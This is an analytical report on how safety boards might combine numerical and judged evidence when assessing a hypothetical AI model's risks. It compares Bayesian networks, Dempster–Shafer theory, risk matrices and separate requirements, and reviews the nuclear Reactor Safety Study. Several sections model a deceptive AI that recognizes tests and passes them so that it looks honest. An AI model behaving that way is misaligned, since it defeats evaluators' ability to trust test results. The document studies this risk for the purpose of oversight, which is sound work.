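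They found it hard to put a credible number on confidence, but thought that trying could improve a safety case by exposing hidden conditions and weak evidence. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they recommend using the figures to compare arguments and ask "what if" questions, and advise against relying on the absolute values. They consider a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators a more realistic goal. For executives, they suggest showing the confidence figure next to ratings of the evidence, the argument and the level of scientific agreement.

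People who work with safety cases are sceptical too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom had a negative view of quantitative methods for assessing confidence. One, who had used Bayesian belief networks, had a positive view.

### A small Bayesian belief network

A Bayesian belief network is a diagram of claims and evidence, with arrows showing which affect which and a table of probabilities for each. When reviewers learn something about one part, such as a test result, the network updates the probabilities of the rest. It can represent relationships that the simpler rules leave out, such as when one hidden weakness makes several pieces of evidence unreliable.

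Consider an invented network with three parts: whether the model is honest, whether it recognizes tests, and whether it passes them. The network needs these probabilities:

- Experts judge that the model has an 80% chance of being honest.
- They also judge that a deceptive model would have a 60% chance of recognizing the tests.
- Test data suggest that an honest model passes 95% of the time, with occasional failures by mistake.
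- In experiments with models that researchers have trained to deceive, those that don't recognize the tests pass 10% of the time, and those that do recognize them pass 95% of the time.

The first step is to work out how often a deceptive model would pass:

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.61

Now suppose the model passes. An honest model that passes has a probability of 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, and a deceptive model that passes has a probability of 0.20 × 0.61 = 0.122. The chance that the model is honest, given that it passed, is therefore:

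0.76 / (0.76 + 0.122) = 86%

The test has raised confidence by only six points. Its 90% detection rate applies only to deceptive models that don't recognize the tests. Applying that rate to all deceptive models, and multiplying the remaining 10% doubt by the 20% left over from the experts' 80% confidence, would wrongly give a much higher figure of 98%.

| Chance that a deceptive model recognizes the tests | Confidence that the model is honest after it passes |
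|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 20% | 93% |
| 60% | 86% |
| 100% | 80% |

In the last row, a deceptive model passes as often as an honest one, so the result adds nothing to the experts' initial judgement.

The network can also help the developer decide what to study next. Suppose the developer improved the tests so that they caught every deceptive model that didn't recognize that it was being tested. With awareness still at 60%, a pass would give 87% confidence, only about one point more than before. If better research on awareness lowered the 60% to 20%, a pass on the original tests would give 93%, so the developer would learn more by studying awareness.

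But the answer depends heavily on the experts' starting point. If they had begun at 50%, a pass would have brought them only to 61%. Nobody has measured how often models of this kind are honest in real use, so the test data can't show which starting point is right. The network lets people see the disagreement and how much it affects the answer.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a similar network for software testing and say its probabilities were "plucked from the air". They value it for the relationships it shows between the parts. They recommend such networks for steps with complicated dependencies, and simpler rules elsewhere. They also warn against generating a network automatically from a safety case. A safety case records which claims support which conclusion, but it usually doesn't record that one hidden trait could undermine two kinds of evidence, so someone has to identify that dependency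 and add it.

### Graydon and Holloway's critique

The best-known criticism of these methods is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), in which two NASA researchers examined 12 techniques, five of them based on Bayesian belief networks. They looked for cases where each technique gave an implausible answer, and found one for nine of the 12. For the other three, the published papers offered no suitable worked example to adapt.

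In one counterexample, Graydon and Holloway consider a system with 21 hazards and a technique based on Dempster–Shafer theory, which scores belief and uncertainty separately. The evidence that engineers have eliminated each of the first 20 hazards scores 0.8 for sufficiency, and the whole argument, including the evidence on the last hazard, scores 0.801. They then suppose that the evidence on one of the 20 collapses and its score falls to 0.05. Because the evidence on the other 19 is still strong, the overall score falls only to 0.765, which the technique still rates as acceptable even though one hazard may be out of control.

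When they merge those 19 hazards into one, the overall score drops to 0.079 and the technique rejects the argument, even though the system and the evidence are the same. The result therefore depends on how finely the analyst divided the list.

Bloomfield and Rushby admit that with most methods, including their own new ones, one weak subclaim among many barely changes the calculated confidence. They reply that under Assurance 2.0, such an argument would never reach the calculation. Reviewers would not accept that engineers had eliminated a hazard when the evidence for this had collapsed, so the argument would fail the check for soundness and the developer would have to fix it first.

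That answers the counterexample as it stands, but the reviewers' yes-or-no judgement catches the problem without any help from the calculation. The reply is also less convincing for a claim that is doubtful but not hopeless. Bloomfield and Rushby give no numerical cut-off for treating a claim as true, so it is unclear whether reviewers who are 70% confident in the claim about deception may do so. If they may not, Model M has no overall confidence figure, and if they may, the weighted sum can hide the weakness behind a strong cyber result. Bloomfield and Rushby rightly say that the numbers can expose weak claims that reviewers have accepted as true, but reviewers would see the weakness from the 70% itself, not from the total.

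Bloomfield and Rushby also consider a version of the problem that the result depends on how the list is divided. With one subclaim at 95% and another at 50%, a simple average is 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this example contrived, saying that an argument usually divides naturally and that a smaller piece of evidence should inspire less confidence than the whole. If a developer cut one series of tests into ten parts, for example, each part would deserve less than 95% confidence.

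The example is fairly realistic for a partly quantified safety case, because analysts break down the risks they understand. Murray and colleagues had good reasons to divide cyber risk into nine scenarios, while nobody has a comparable breakdown of deception. With equal weights, Model M's three hazards have an average confidence of 83%. If the developer replaced the cyber claim with nine scenarios at 99% each, the average would rise to 94.6%, even though nothing about deception or large-scale misuse had changed. Reviewers can prevent this by giving the nine scenarios the same total weight as the original claim, but they then again have to choose weights without knowing how large the unmeasured risks are.

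The reply is strongest on another counterexample. Graydon and Holloway found that in one technique based on Bayesian networks, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a side-claim and multiply by their confidence in it, so the same change would lower their figure from 89.9% to less than 0.1%. This is much more sensible, and it matters for frontier AI, where nobody can be sure that the list of hazards is complete.

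Graydon and Holloway's broader complaint was that hardly anyone had tested whether these techniques work. Papers on only two of the 12 techniques reported any empirical assessment. One was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate, though they had only seen a presentation about it. The other was an experiment with 31 master's students that used the same data to set up the technique and to assess it, which makes the results look better than they would on new arguments.

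Bloomfield and Rushby's reply contains no experiment either. They show that their rules avoid certain absurd results, but not that the resulting figures are accurate. Graydon and Holloway suggest three ways to test a technique. Different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar results. Different acceptable arguments for the same system should also give similar results. Systems with higher confidence scores should have fewer accidents.

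The last test would take years and require a large record of accidents, which frontier AI lacks. Researchers could carry out the first two now by giving several teams the same system, asking each to write a safety case and having other teams calculate confidence in all of them. Barrett and colleagues got consistent answers from their simulated experts when they repeated the procedure. But consistency is only a minimum requirement because, as Graydon and Holloway observe, a technique that always gave medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable.

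## Which methods combine numbers and judgements without giving everything a number?

Assurance 2.0 and Bayesian networks need a probability for every claim, so the reviewers of Model M have to choose one for deception even if they have little basis for it. Other methods let them give a range, leave some of their belief uncommitted, pick a category or set a separate requirement for each risk. All of these methods still require judgement, but at different steps.

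### Probability ranges and rules for choosing

Imprecise probability represents a belief as a set of probabilities, called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion that fits the evidence. One member might put the risk of deception in Model M at 1 in 100,000 a year and another at 1 in 100.

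A classic argument for this approach involves an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue and the second that it is less likely, so no single probability for blue explains both. Supporters of imprecise probability think it is reasonable to prefer known odds. Others suggest that people suspect that whoever offers the bet knows more than they do. A safety board has some reason to suspect the same of the developer, who wrote the safety case.

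Once the board has a range, it needs a rule for choosing between options. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several:

- Worst case: choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest.
- Best case: choose the option whose highest expected value is highest.
- Interval dominance: rule out an option if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest.
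- Maximality: rule out an option if some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range.
- E-admissibility: keep only the options that are best for at least one probability in the range.

To use these rules for Model M, the board has to put benefits and harms on one scale. Suppose again that a release is worth $100 million to the developer, and that the board counts harm at the defined level as a loss of $100 billion. The expected loss then equals the benefit at a total risk of 0.001, which matches the threshold. Releasing the model only to vetted customers is worth $30 million and cuts the total risk by 90%. The board could also release the model unchanged a month later, which would cost the developer $10 million without making anyone safer.

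| Option | Expected value if the total risk of a full release is 0.0001 | Expected value if it is 0.0154 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $90 million | −$1,440 million |
| Release unchanged in a month | $80 million | −$1,450 million |
| Release to vetted customers | $29 million | −$124 million |
| Don't release | 0 | 0 |

Troffaes's own example has six bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. The next table shows which options remain under each rule in both examples.

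| Rule | Bets on the coin | Options for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The bet that pays 2.35 either way | Don't release |
| Best case | The bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads | Release now |
| Interval dominance | Five of the six | All four |
| Maximality | Four of the six | All except the delay |
| E-admissibility | Three of the six | All except the delay |

With the same ranges, a cautious board refuses the release, an optimistic one approves it, and a board using any of the other rules still has to choose. Interval dominance doesn't even rule out the pointless delay, because it ignores that both releases face the same unknown risk. But it needs fewer calculations than maximality, so Troffaes suggests it as a quick first filter.

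The worst-case rule probably suits a safety board best, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. In the coin example, however, it selects the guaranteed 2.35, which is not the best bet at any probability in the range. Choosing at random between two of the other bets, with suitable odds, would give an expected 2.40 whatever the chance of heads. Refusing to release Model M is easier to defend, because it is the best option whenever the total risk is above 0.003. But under the worst-case rule, the decision depends mainly on the highest plausible risk of deception, which has very little evidence behind it.

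Better evidence can reduce disagreement between the rules. If the developer showed that the risks from deception and large-scale misuse were each at most 0.0002, the total risk would be at most 0.0008. Releasing now would then be worth at least $20 million, and releasing only to vetted customers at least $22 million. Refusal would no longer be the best option under any rule, and the vetted release would be narrowly best under the worst-case rule.

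### When ranges don't respond sensibly to evidence

A range of probabilities can be too wide for evidence to change it. In the earlier network of honesty and test awareness, a pass raised confidence that the model was honest from 50% to 61%, or from 80% to 86%. Reviewers who started with a range of 50–80% would therefore end with 61–86%. If they started with 0–100%, their range would stay the same, because a test result doesn't change a probability of 0% or 100%. Philosophers call this belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley accepted it as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance, while the philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that complete ignorance is never a legitimate starting point. If a safety board's reviewers start with "we have no idea how likely deception is", test results can't change their range, so they have to rule out part of it before testing can help.

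New evidence can also widen a range of probabilities, which philosophers call dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle by Roger White in which someone writes a statement on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You don't know which side is heads, and you have no idea whether the statement is true. Before the toss, you think the chance of heads is 50%. The coin then lands with the statement face up, so it has landed heads only if the statement is true, and your range for heads becomes 0–100%.

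White regards this as a defect in the theory. Its defenders reply that the committee members have each updated correctly and disagree only because they started with different views about the statement. A board could face a similar problem if a test result were evidence that a model is honest under one theory of how the model works, and evidence that it isn't under another. The wider range would then accurately describe the board's position, but the board would not welcome it after an expensive study.

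The worst-case rule can also give bad results when decisions are made one at a time. Suppose one bet loses $10 if a coin lands heads and wins $15 if it lands tails, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but someone who knows nothing about the coin and applies the rule to each bet separately would refuse both. A board that reviews safeguards separately could likewise reject two that would be worth having together. Some decision rules avoid this result, but philosophers disagree about whether a rational person has to use them.

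*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies this theory to AI policy, comparing regulation to checking whether a financial position is acceptable under a set of plausible stress-test scenarios. For Model M, a regulator could ask whether the release would be acceptable to every member of the committee, which is close to the worst-case rule. The regulator would still have to decide who belongs on the committee.

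### Leaving some belief uncommitted

Dempster–Shafer theory separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby explain it with the example of a noisy sensor pointed at a signal light. The sensor may give some support to "red" and, when it can't tell red from yellow, some to "red or yellow". Belief in a conclusion is the total weight of the evidence that implies it. The conclusion's plausibility is one minus the belief that it is false.

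Suppose reviewers are judging whether Model M's risk of deception is acceptable. They give a weight of 0.6 to "acceptable", 0.1 to "unacceptable" and 0.3 to "unknown". Belief in acceptability is 0.6, and plausibility is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the reviewers gave a single confidence figure of 60%, they would have to report 40% doubt, even though only a quarter of that doubt comes from evidence against the model.

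The board still needs a rule for using the two figures. If it requires a belief of at least 0.8, it refuses the release, and if it requires a plausibility of at least 0.8, it approves. Requiring belief seems more appropriate for safety, because a developer could meet the plausibility requirement by doing no tests, which would leave all the weight on "unknown" and make plausibility 1.

Dempster's rule combines independent sources. Suppose the weights above come from alignment tests, and monitoring gives 0.5 to "acceptable", 0.2 to "unacceptable" and 0.3 to "unknown". The reviewers multiply every weight from one source by every weight from the other:

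| | Monitoring: acceptable (0.5) | Monitoring: unacceptable (0.2) | Monitoring: unknown (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests: acceptable (0.6) | 0.30 acceptable | 0.12 conflict | 0.18 acceptable |
| Tests: unacceptable (0.1) | 0.05 conflict | 0.02 unacceptable | 0.03 unacceptable |
| Tests: unknown (0.3) | 0.15 acceptable | 0.06 unacceptable | 0.09 unknown |

The products add up to 0.63 for "acceptable", 0.11 for "unacceptable", 0.09 for "unknown" and 0.17 for conflict. The reviewers discard the conflict and divide the rest by 0.83 so that the weights again add up to 1. Belief in acceptability rises to 0.76, and plausibility falls slightly to 0.87.

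This calculation assumes that the sources are independent. If the reviewers mistakenly combined the alignment tests with a second report on the same tests, belief would rise from 0.60 to 0.82 without any new evidence. Any overlap between the tests and the monitoring would cause a similar error.

### Zadeh's counterexample

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. Two doctors examine a patient. One gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and the rule multiplies their figures for it to get 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. It discards the remaining 0.9999 as conflict, then divides 0.0001 by itself so that what is left totals 1. The result is complete certainty that the patient has a tumour, though both doctors thought one very unlikely.

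Two safety reviewers could produce the same result. If one were almost sure that deception risk was low, the other almost sure it was high, and each gave 0.01 to "moderate", the combined verdict would be "moderate" with certainty.

Defenders of the rule reply that the doctors' figures are unreasonable. Each doctor gave zero to the other's main diagnosis, which rules it out completely. If both are right, a tumour is the only possibility left, and ordinary probability theory would give the same answer. Doctors who might be mistaken should leave some weight on "unknown". If each moves 10% of their weight there, Dempster's rule gives about 47% each to meningitis and concussion and only 1% to the tumour.

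Another reply is to change the rule, as Ronald Yager did. His version moves the conflict to "unknown", so belief in the tumour stays at 0.0001 and almost everything else remains undecided. This is much better for a safety board, because strong disagreement between reviewers should lead to more investigation. The first reply is also convincing, but it makes the result depend on how much each source admits it could be wrong, which is difficult to judge when the risk is deception.

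Bloomfield and Rushby see the many alternative rules as a sign that researchers haven't settled how to combine evidence. They accept that the theory could help reviewers judge evidence, but not that it suits the reasoning steps of a safety case. They see it as an attempt to assess all at once whether an argument is sound, whether objections defeat it and how strong it is, and they prefer to answer these questions separately.

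### Subjective logic

Recent work on safety arguments uses a related method called subjective logic. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) represents an opinion as weights for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, plus a base rate, the probability someone would use without any evidence. Reviewers turn an opinion into one probability by multiplying the base rate by the uncertainty and adding the result to the belief. For Model M's weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, a base rate of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.75, and a base rate of 0.2 gives 0.66.

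With r observations in favour of a claim and s against it, the standard formula for uncertainty is:

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

W determines how quickly uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates, and analysts commonly set it to 2. After 3,000 clean tests for deception, uncertainty would be 2/3,002, or less than 0.1%. But if the model recognized 99% of the tests as tests, only 30 would count as evidence, and uncertainty would be 2/32, or about 6%. If it recognized all of them, uncertainty would stay at 100%. The formula doesn't account for whether the model recognized a test, so the reviewers have to remove the recognized tests before using it.

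*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the method to systems already in operation. When a safety indicator fails, reviewers move some weight from belief in the related claim to disbelief and leave uncertainty unchanged. If monitoring after Model M's release found several serious deceptions and the reviewers moved half of their belief, belief would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, disbelief would rise from 0.1 to 0.4, and uncertainty would stay at 0.3. This would be useful for keeping a safety case up to date if the indicator reliably detects deception. No AI developer appears to have based a published safety case on either paper's method.

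### Risk matrices put everything on one scale

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other, and a rating such as "low" or "high" in each cell. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, each axis typically has three to eight bands, which may be verbal, semi-quantitative or fully quantitative. Analysts can therefore place a measured risk and one estimated by judgement on the same grid.

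*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses likelihood levels that each cover a factor of ten, and combines them with severity levels to give a risk level from 0 to 9. For yearly probabilities, likelihood level 5 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which includes Model M's cyber risk of 1 to 4 in 10,000. The range for deception covers levels 4, 5 and 6. Most of the range for large-scale misuse also falls within these levels, ending partway through level 6. If the assessors choose the middle level for both, all three hazards receive level 5. Because the three are defined by the same level of harm, they then fall in the same cell of the risk matrix.

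The three risks now look equal in the matrix, although the highest plausible risk of deception is 25 times the highest plausible cyber risk. The matrix also doesn't show the total risk, which would be almost three times the threshold for three hazards near the top of level 5. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes an international standard for risk assessment that lists this as a limitation of the method: nobody can define how many low risks are equivalent to a medium one.

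### Cox's critique

In 2008 the risk analyst Anthony Cox showed that a risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats his example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The one-ounce leak would be rated negligible in severity and medium overall, while the ten-pound leak would be rated high overall. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

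The problem is worse when severe events are also rare. Cox illustrated this with the relationship frequency = z − severity, where risk is frequency multiplied by severity. Suppose z = 0.75 and a two-by-two matrix divides "low" from "high" at 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 has a risk of 0.035, but the matrix rates it medium because its severity is high. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 has a risk of 0.14, four times as large, but the matrix rates it low. Every medium risk here is smaller than every low one, so a board would do better to rank them at random than to use the matrix.

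Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Julian Talbot, a risk practitioner who defends matrices, quotes this result but objects that Cox's paper gave a poor example of how to define consequences and barely described likelihood. Better definitions would reduce ambiguity but wouldn't remove the ranking errors, which come from placing a range of values in one cell.

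Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix for these errors on 12 real risks, all infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition Cox had warned about. The matrix still separated the medium risks from the low ones correctly, though risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. It ranked risks wrongly only when the researchers added invented hazards based on the pattern in the data. They conclude that organizations shouldn't abandon matrices "wholesale", but should use them to inform decisions without letting them drive the outcome.

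This gives AI developers only limited reassurance. The researchers had frequency data for the infections, so they could check the matrix against a calculated risk, but nobody can do this for deception. Likelihood and severity are also probably negatively correlated in AI safety, because developers put the strongest safeguards on the most severe hazards.

Other defenders stress that matrices help people work consistently. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, says that matrices give an assessment useful structure and transparency, but that a rating is useful only if it has a clear and preferably quantitative meaning. *The risk matrix approach* argues for using matrices to write medical guidelines, but acknowledges that they have poor resolution and can put risks in the wrong category.

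*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) found in two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, that matrices were not always better than text. People understood the matrices better when the labels made clear that each band was several times larger than the one before. Such labels would matter for a scale in factors of ten, where level 6 can look only slightly worse than level 5.

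Two other responses are more radical. Krisper would replace risk matrices with ranges, probability distributions and simulation. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) would keep the matrices but base the ratings on probabilistic forecasts. Both could work for cyber risk, but they don't solve the problem of deception, because someone would first have to supply the distribution or the forecast.

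### Scores that look like measurements

Some organizations go further and calculate with the ranks. One AI developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64 using this formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The review gave the developer no credit for a precisely defined method, because it was unclear how the developer scored each component.

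Multiplying ranks is also a mathematical problem because it treats them as measurements. If each of the three factors runs from 1 to 4, which would fit the range of 1 to 64, a frequent hazard that is fairly easy to detect could score 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. A rare hazard that starts suddenly and is very hard to detect could also score 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. The equal scores don't show that the two hazards are equally dangerous. The formula also needs a rating for detectability, which the developer doesn't know in the case of deception.

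Ranks are easier to defend when nobody does arithmetic with them. *AI Harmonics* (2025) recommends ordered severity categories, such as "minor", "moderate" and "severe", when numbers are unavailable or unreliable. It argues that the distance between psychological, financial and physical harm may have no meaningful numerical value. A board could use such categories to decide which hazards need attention first, but not to show that Model M's total risk is below 1 in 1,000.

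### A separate requirement for each risk

The board can also avoid combining the risks by setting a separate requirement for each hazard. A model has to pass the test for every hazard, and good results on one can't compensate for bad results on another. Some requirements can be numerical and others verbal. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal, and it contains no probability.

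For Model M, the board might set these requirements:

| Hazard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | The estimated risk is at most 4 in 10,000 a year |
| Deception | Outside reviewers find no serious deception in three months of monitored internal use, and a person has to approve every irreversible action |
| Large-scale misuse | A paid team of attackers fails to get past the safeguards in 1,000 hours |

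In weighted scoring, a common form of multi-criteria analysis, the board scores the model on each criterion and takes a weighted sum. Suppose Model M scores 95 out of 100 for cyber safety, 30 for honesty and 70 for resistance to large-scale misuse, with weights of 50%, 25% and 25%. Its total is 72.5, so it would pass with an overall pass mark of 70. If each criterion had its own pass mark of 60, it would fail on honesty.

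The weights also determine how large a gain on one score makes up for a loss on another. With these weights, raising the cyber score from 95 to 100 makes up for a ten-point fall in honesty. Weighted scoring does make this trade-off visible, and a board can change the weights to see whether the decision changes. But someone still has to decide how many points of cyber safety a point of honesty is worth, and a developer can improve the total by working on whatever is easiest to measure.

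Adding risks together is sometimes right. If all three of Model M's hazards had reliable probabilities for the same level of harm, a reduction of 0.0003 in one would offset an increase of 0.0003 in another, and the board should allow that offset. Separate requirements are most useful when the board has no such common scale.

### What separate requirements cost

Separate requirements can block a system whose total risk is low. Suppose another model had a cyber risk of 0.0006 and well-supported upper limits of 0.0001 for each of the other hazards. Its total risk would be at most 0.0008, below the threshold, but it would fail the cyber requirement. The board would also have to reject a change that greatly reduced deception if the change raised the cyber risk from 0.0004 to 0.00045, for example by keeping sensitive logs.

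Adding requirements also blocks more safe models. If each test wrongly fails a safe model 10% of the time and the errors are independent, three tests would block 27% of safe models and ten would block 65%. A developer could make each test easier to pass, but this would let more unsafe models through.

Risks assessed by judgement lead to disputes about how strict the standard should be. The requirement on deception doesn't specify which deceptions are "serious" or how thoroughly reviewers have to search. METR similarly criticised Anthropic for not specifying how much misbehaviour would count as a sign of dangerous goals. It would help to settle such questions before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a developer that wants to release the model can argue that each failure was minor, and a critic can argue that no test was hard enough.

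Even if a model meets every requirement, the board doesn't know its total risk. The requirements for deception and large-scale misuse don't put an upper limit on the probability of harm unless there is evidence connecting the tests to that probability. A board that approves Model M on this basis is saying it considers the precautions sufficient, which is weaker than saying the total risk is below 0.001.

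AI developers already use parts of this approach. OpenAI, for example, has proposed vetoes for training runs and decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Nuclear regulators also combine numerical estimates with requirements that a plant must meet regardless of its estimated risk.

For Model M, I would start with separate requirements and use probability ranges to check the total risk where the evidence supports them. Weighted scores could then help choose between models that meet every requirement.

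| Method | What it needs | What it outputs | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise probability | A defensible range for each risk, values for the outcomes and a decision rule | One option, or several that the rule can't separate | The rule or an unsupported upper limit can decide the outcome; very wide ranges don't respond to evidence |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | Weights for "acceptable", "unacceptable" and "unknown", and independent sources | Belief and plausibility | It counts shared evidence twice and can turn strong conflict into false certainty |
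| Risk matrix or score | A likelihood and severity category for each hazard | A rating or rank | It can reverse the order of risks, hide wide ranges and suggest that ranks are measurements |
| Separate requirements | A test and a pass mark for each risk | Pass or fail | It can block low-risk systems, and a pass doesn't establish the total risk |
| Weighted scoring | Scores on comparable scales, and weights | One total for each option | A good score on a measured risk can hide a serious failure on a judged one |

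## How have nuclear and space agencies decided when some hazards had no number?

In the summer of 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked a team under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to estimate the risk that commercial nuclear power plants posed to the public. About 50 plants were running when the team finished, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity. The team had no such accidents to count, so it had to calculate their probability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator during the work, published the report in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called WASH-1400.

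### What the Reactor Safety Study counted

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and traces what happens next if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a system to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. Murray and colleagues broke cyberattacks into steps in a similar way, but the nuclear team had better data for many of its steps, because pumps and valves fail often enough that their failures can be counted.

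The team estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and thought the true figure could be up to five times higher or lower. For the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. According to the study, most core melts would kill nobody, and the chance that an accident at any of the 100 plants would quickly kill 1,000 or more people was one in a million per year.

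The Executive Summary, which the public and policymakers read far more than any other part of the study, compared these figures with everyday risks. It put an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, against 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. It rated a reactor accident with 1,000 deaths as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many people. The summary said it made no judgement on whether the risk was acceptable, but the comparisons clearly encouraged readers to make one.

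The graphs behind these comparisons were the study's most prominent figures, and they showed only deaths soon after an accident. The study also calculated the cancers that would follow later, but gave them in a table elsewhere in the summary. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, it predicted fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades.

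The study had no figure for sabotage. Many people had asked the team to include it, but the main report says that "no convincing way could be found" to estimate its probability. The team believed that plants would be hard to sabotage badly enough to harm the public. The Executive Summary doesn't mention sabotage, even in its answer to the question of how the team knew it had included all accidents. Model M's developer would be making a similar omission if it sent its board the cyber estimate and deleted the other two rows.

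### What the Lewis review found

After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, the NRC appointed a review group in 1977 that included previous critics, previous defenders and people who had not been involved. In its report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the group praised the method but not how the team had carried it out. The group couldn't tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. The team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which raised the estimate. It had also poorly handled common-cause failures, in which one event, such as an earthquake, disables several systems at once, and this may have lowered the estimate.

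They were certain, though, that a factor of five was too narrow a range, but they had no better figure to offer. Lewis later said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

One fault that Lewis and colleagues found is particularly relevant to risks described in words. In some emergencies, a reactor has to shut down at once by inserting its control rods. The team they criticized had upper and lower bounds, a factor of a million apart, for the chance that a common cause would stop the rods from working. It took the geometric mean of the bounds (the square root of their product), which was 1,000 times smaller than the upper bound. Lewis and colleagues called this practice "most deplorable" because the lower bound had no relevance to whether the rods would fail.

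The same shortcut would get Model M released. The geometric means of its three ranges are 0.0002 for cyber misuse, about 0.0003 for deception and about 0.0002 for large-scale misuse. They add up to about 0.0007, which is below the threshold of 0.001 mainly because of an arbitrary lower bound of 1 in 100,000, not because anyone has learned anything new about deception.

Lewis and colleagues also examined whether the study had missed any important accidents. They wrote that no event tree can be mathematically complete, so they asked whether analysts could show with reasonable assurance that they had left out only small contributions. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the total risk. Nobody had found such an omission since the study came out, but some members of the group had "a nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted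 that the method could ever establish with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show.

There was too little operating experience to check the study's estimate closely. The largest US commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, this gives an upper bound on the chance of a core melt of 1 in 100 per reactor per year, which is 200 times the study's estimate.

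They agreed with the decision by Rasmussen's team to leave out sabotage, calling the omission "deliberate, and proper" because nobody could estimate the probability with any confidence. They also advised that when analysts don't have enough data, they should state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding) that which is unquantifiable". This is good advice, as long as readers of the summary can see what is missing.

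### The regulator's response and Three Mile Island

The NRC accepted these findings in January 1979. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew any endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. The NRC would also send out the study only with the Lewis report.

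Some in the industry thought that the reviewers had been too harsh. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, cites a report by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which found that the study under review had perhaps understated its error bounds, but not necessarily "greatly". *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a contractor report by Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high. Although this report defended the study's conclusion, it also estimated that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

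Ten weeks after the policy statement, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The plant lost its normal supply of cooling water, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. By the study's estimate, the chance of a core melt in 300 reactor-years was about 1.5%, or about 7% at the top of its range. One accident can't prove the estimate wrong, but it fits the reviewers' complaint that the range was too narrow better than the claim that the estimate was 12 times too high.

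The study was much more useful as a guide to what could go wrong. It identified small coolant leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error as important contributors to risk. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues criticized the NRC for not giving them enough priority. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the study with identifying the weaknesses that led to the accident. The NRC could have acted on the study's ranking of risks without trusting its estimate of the total risk.

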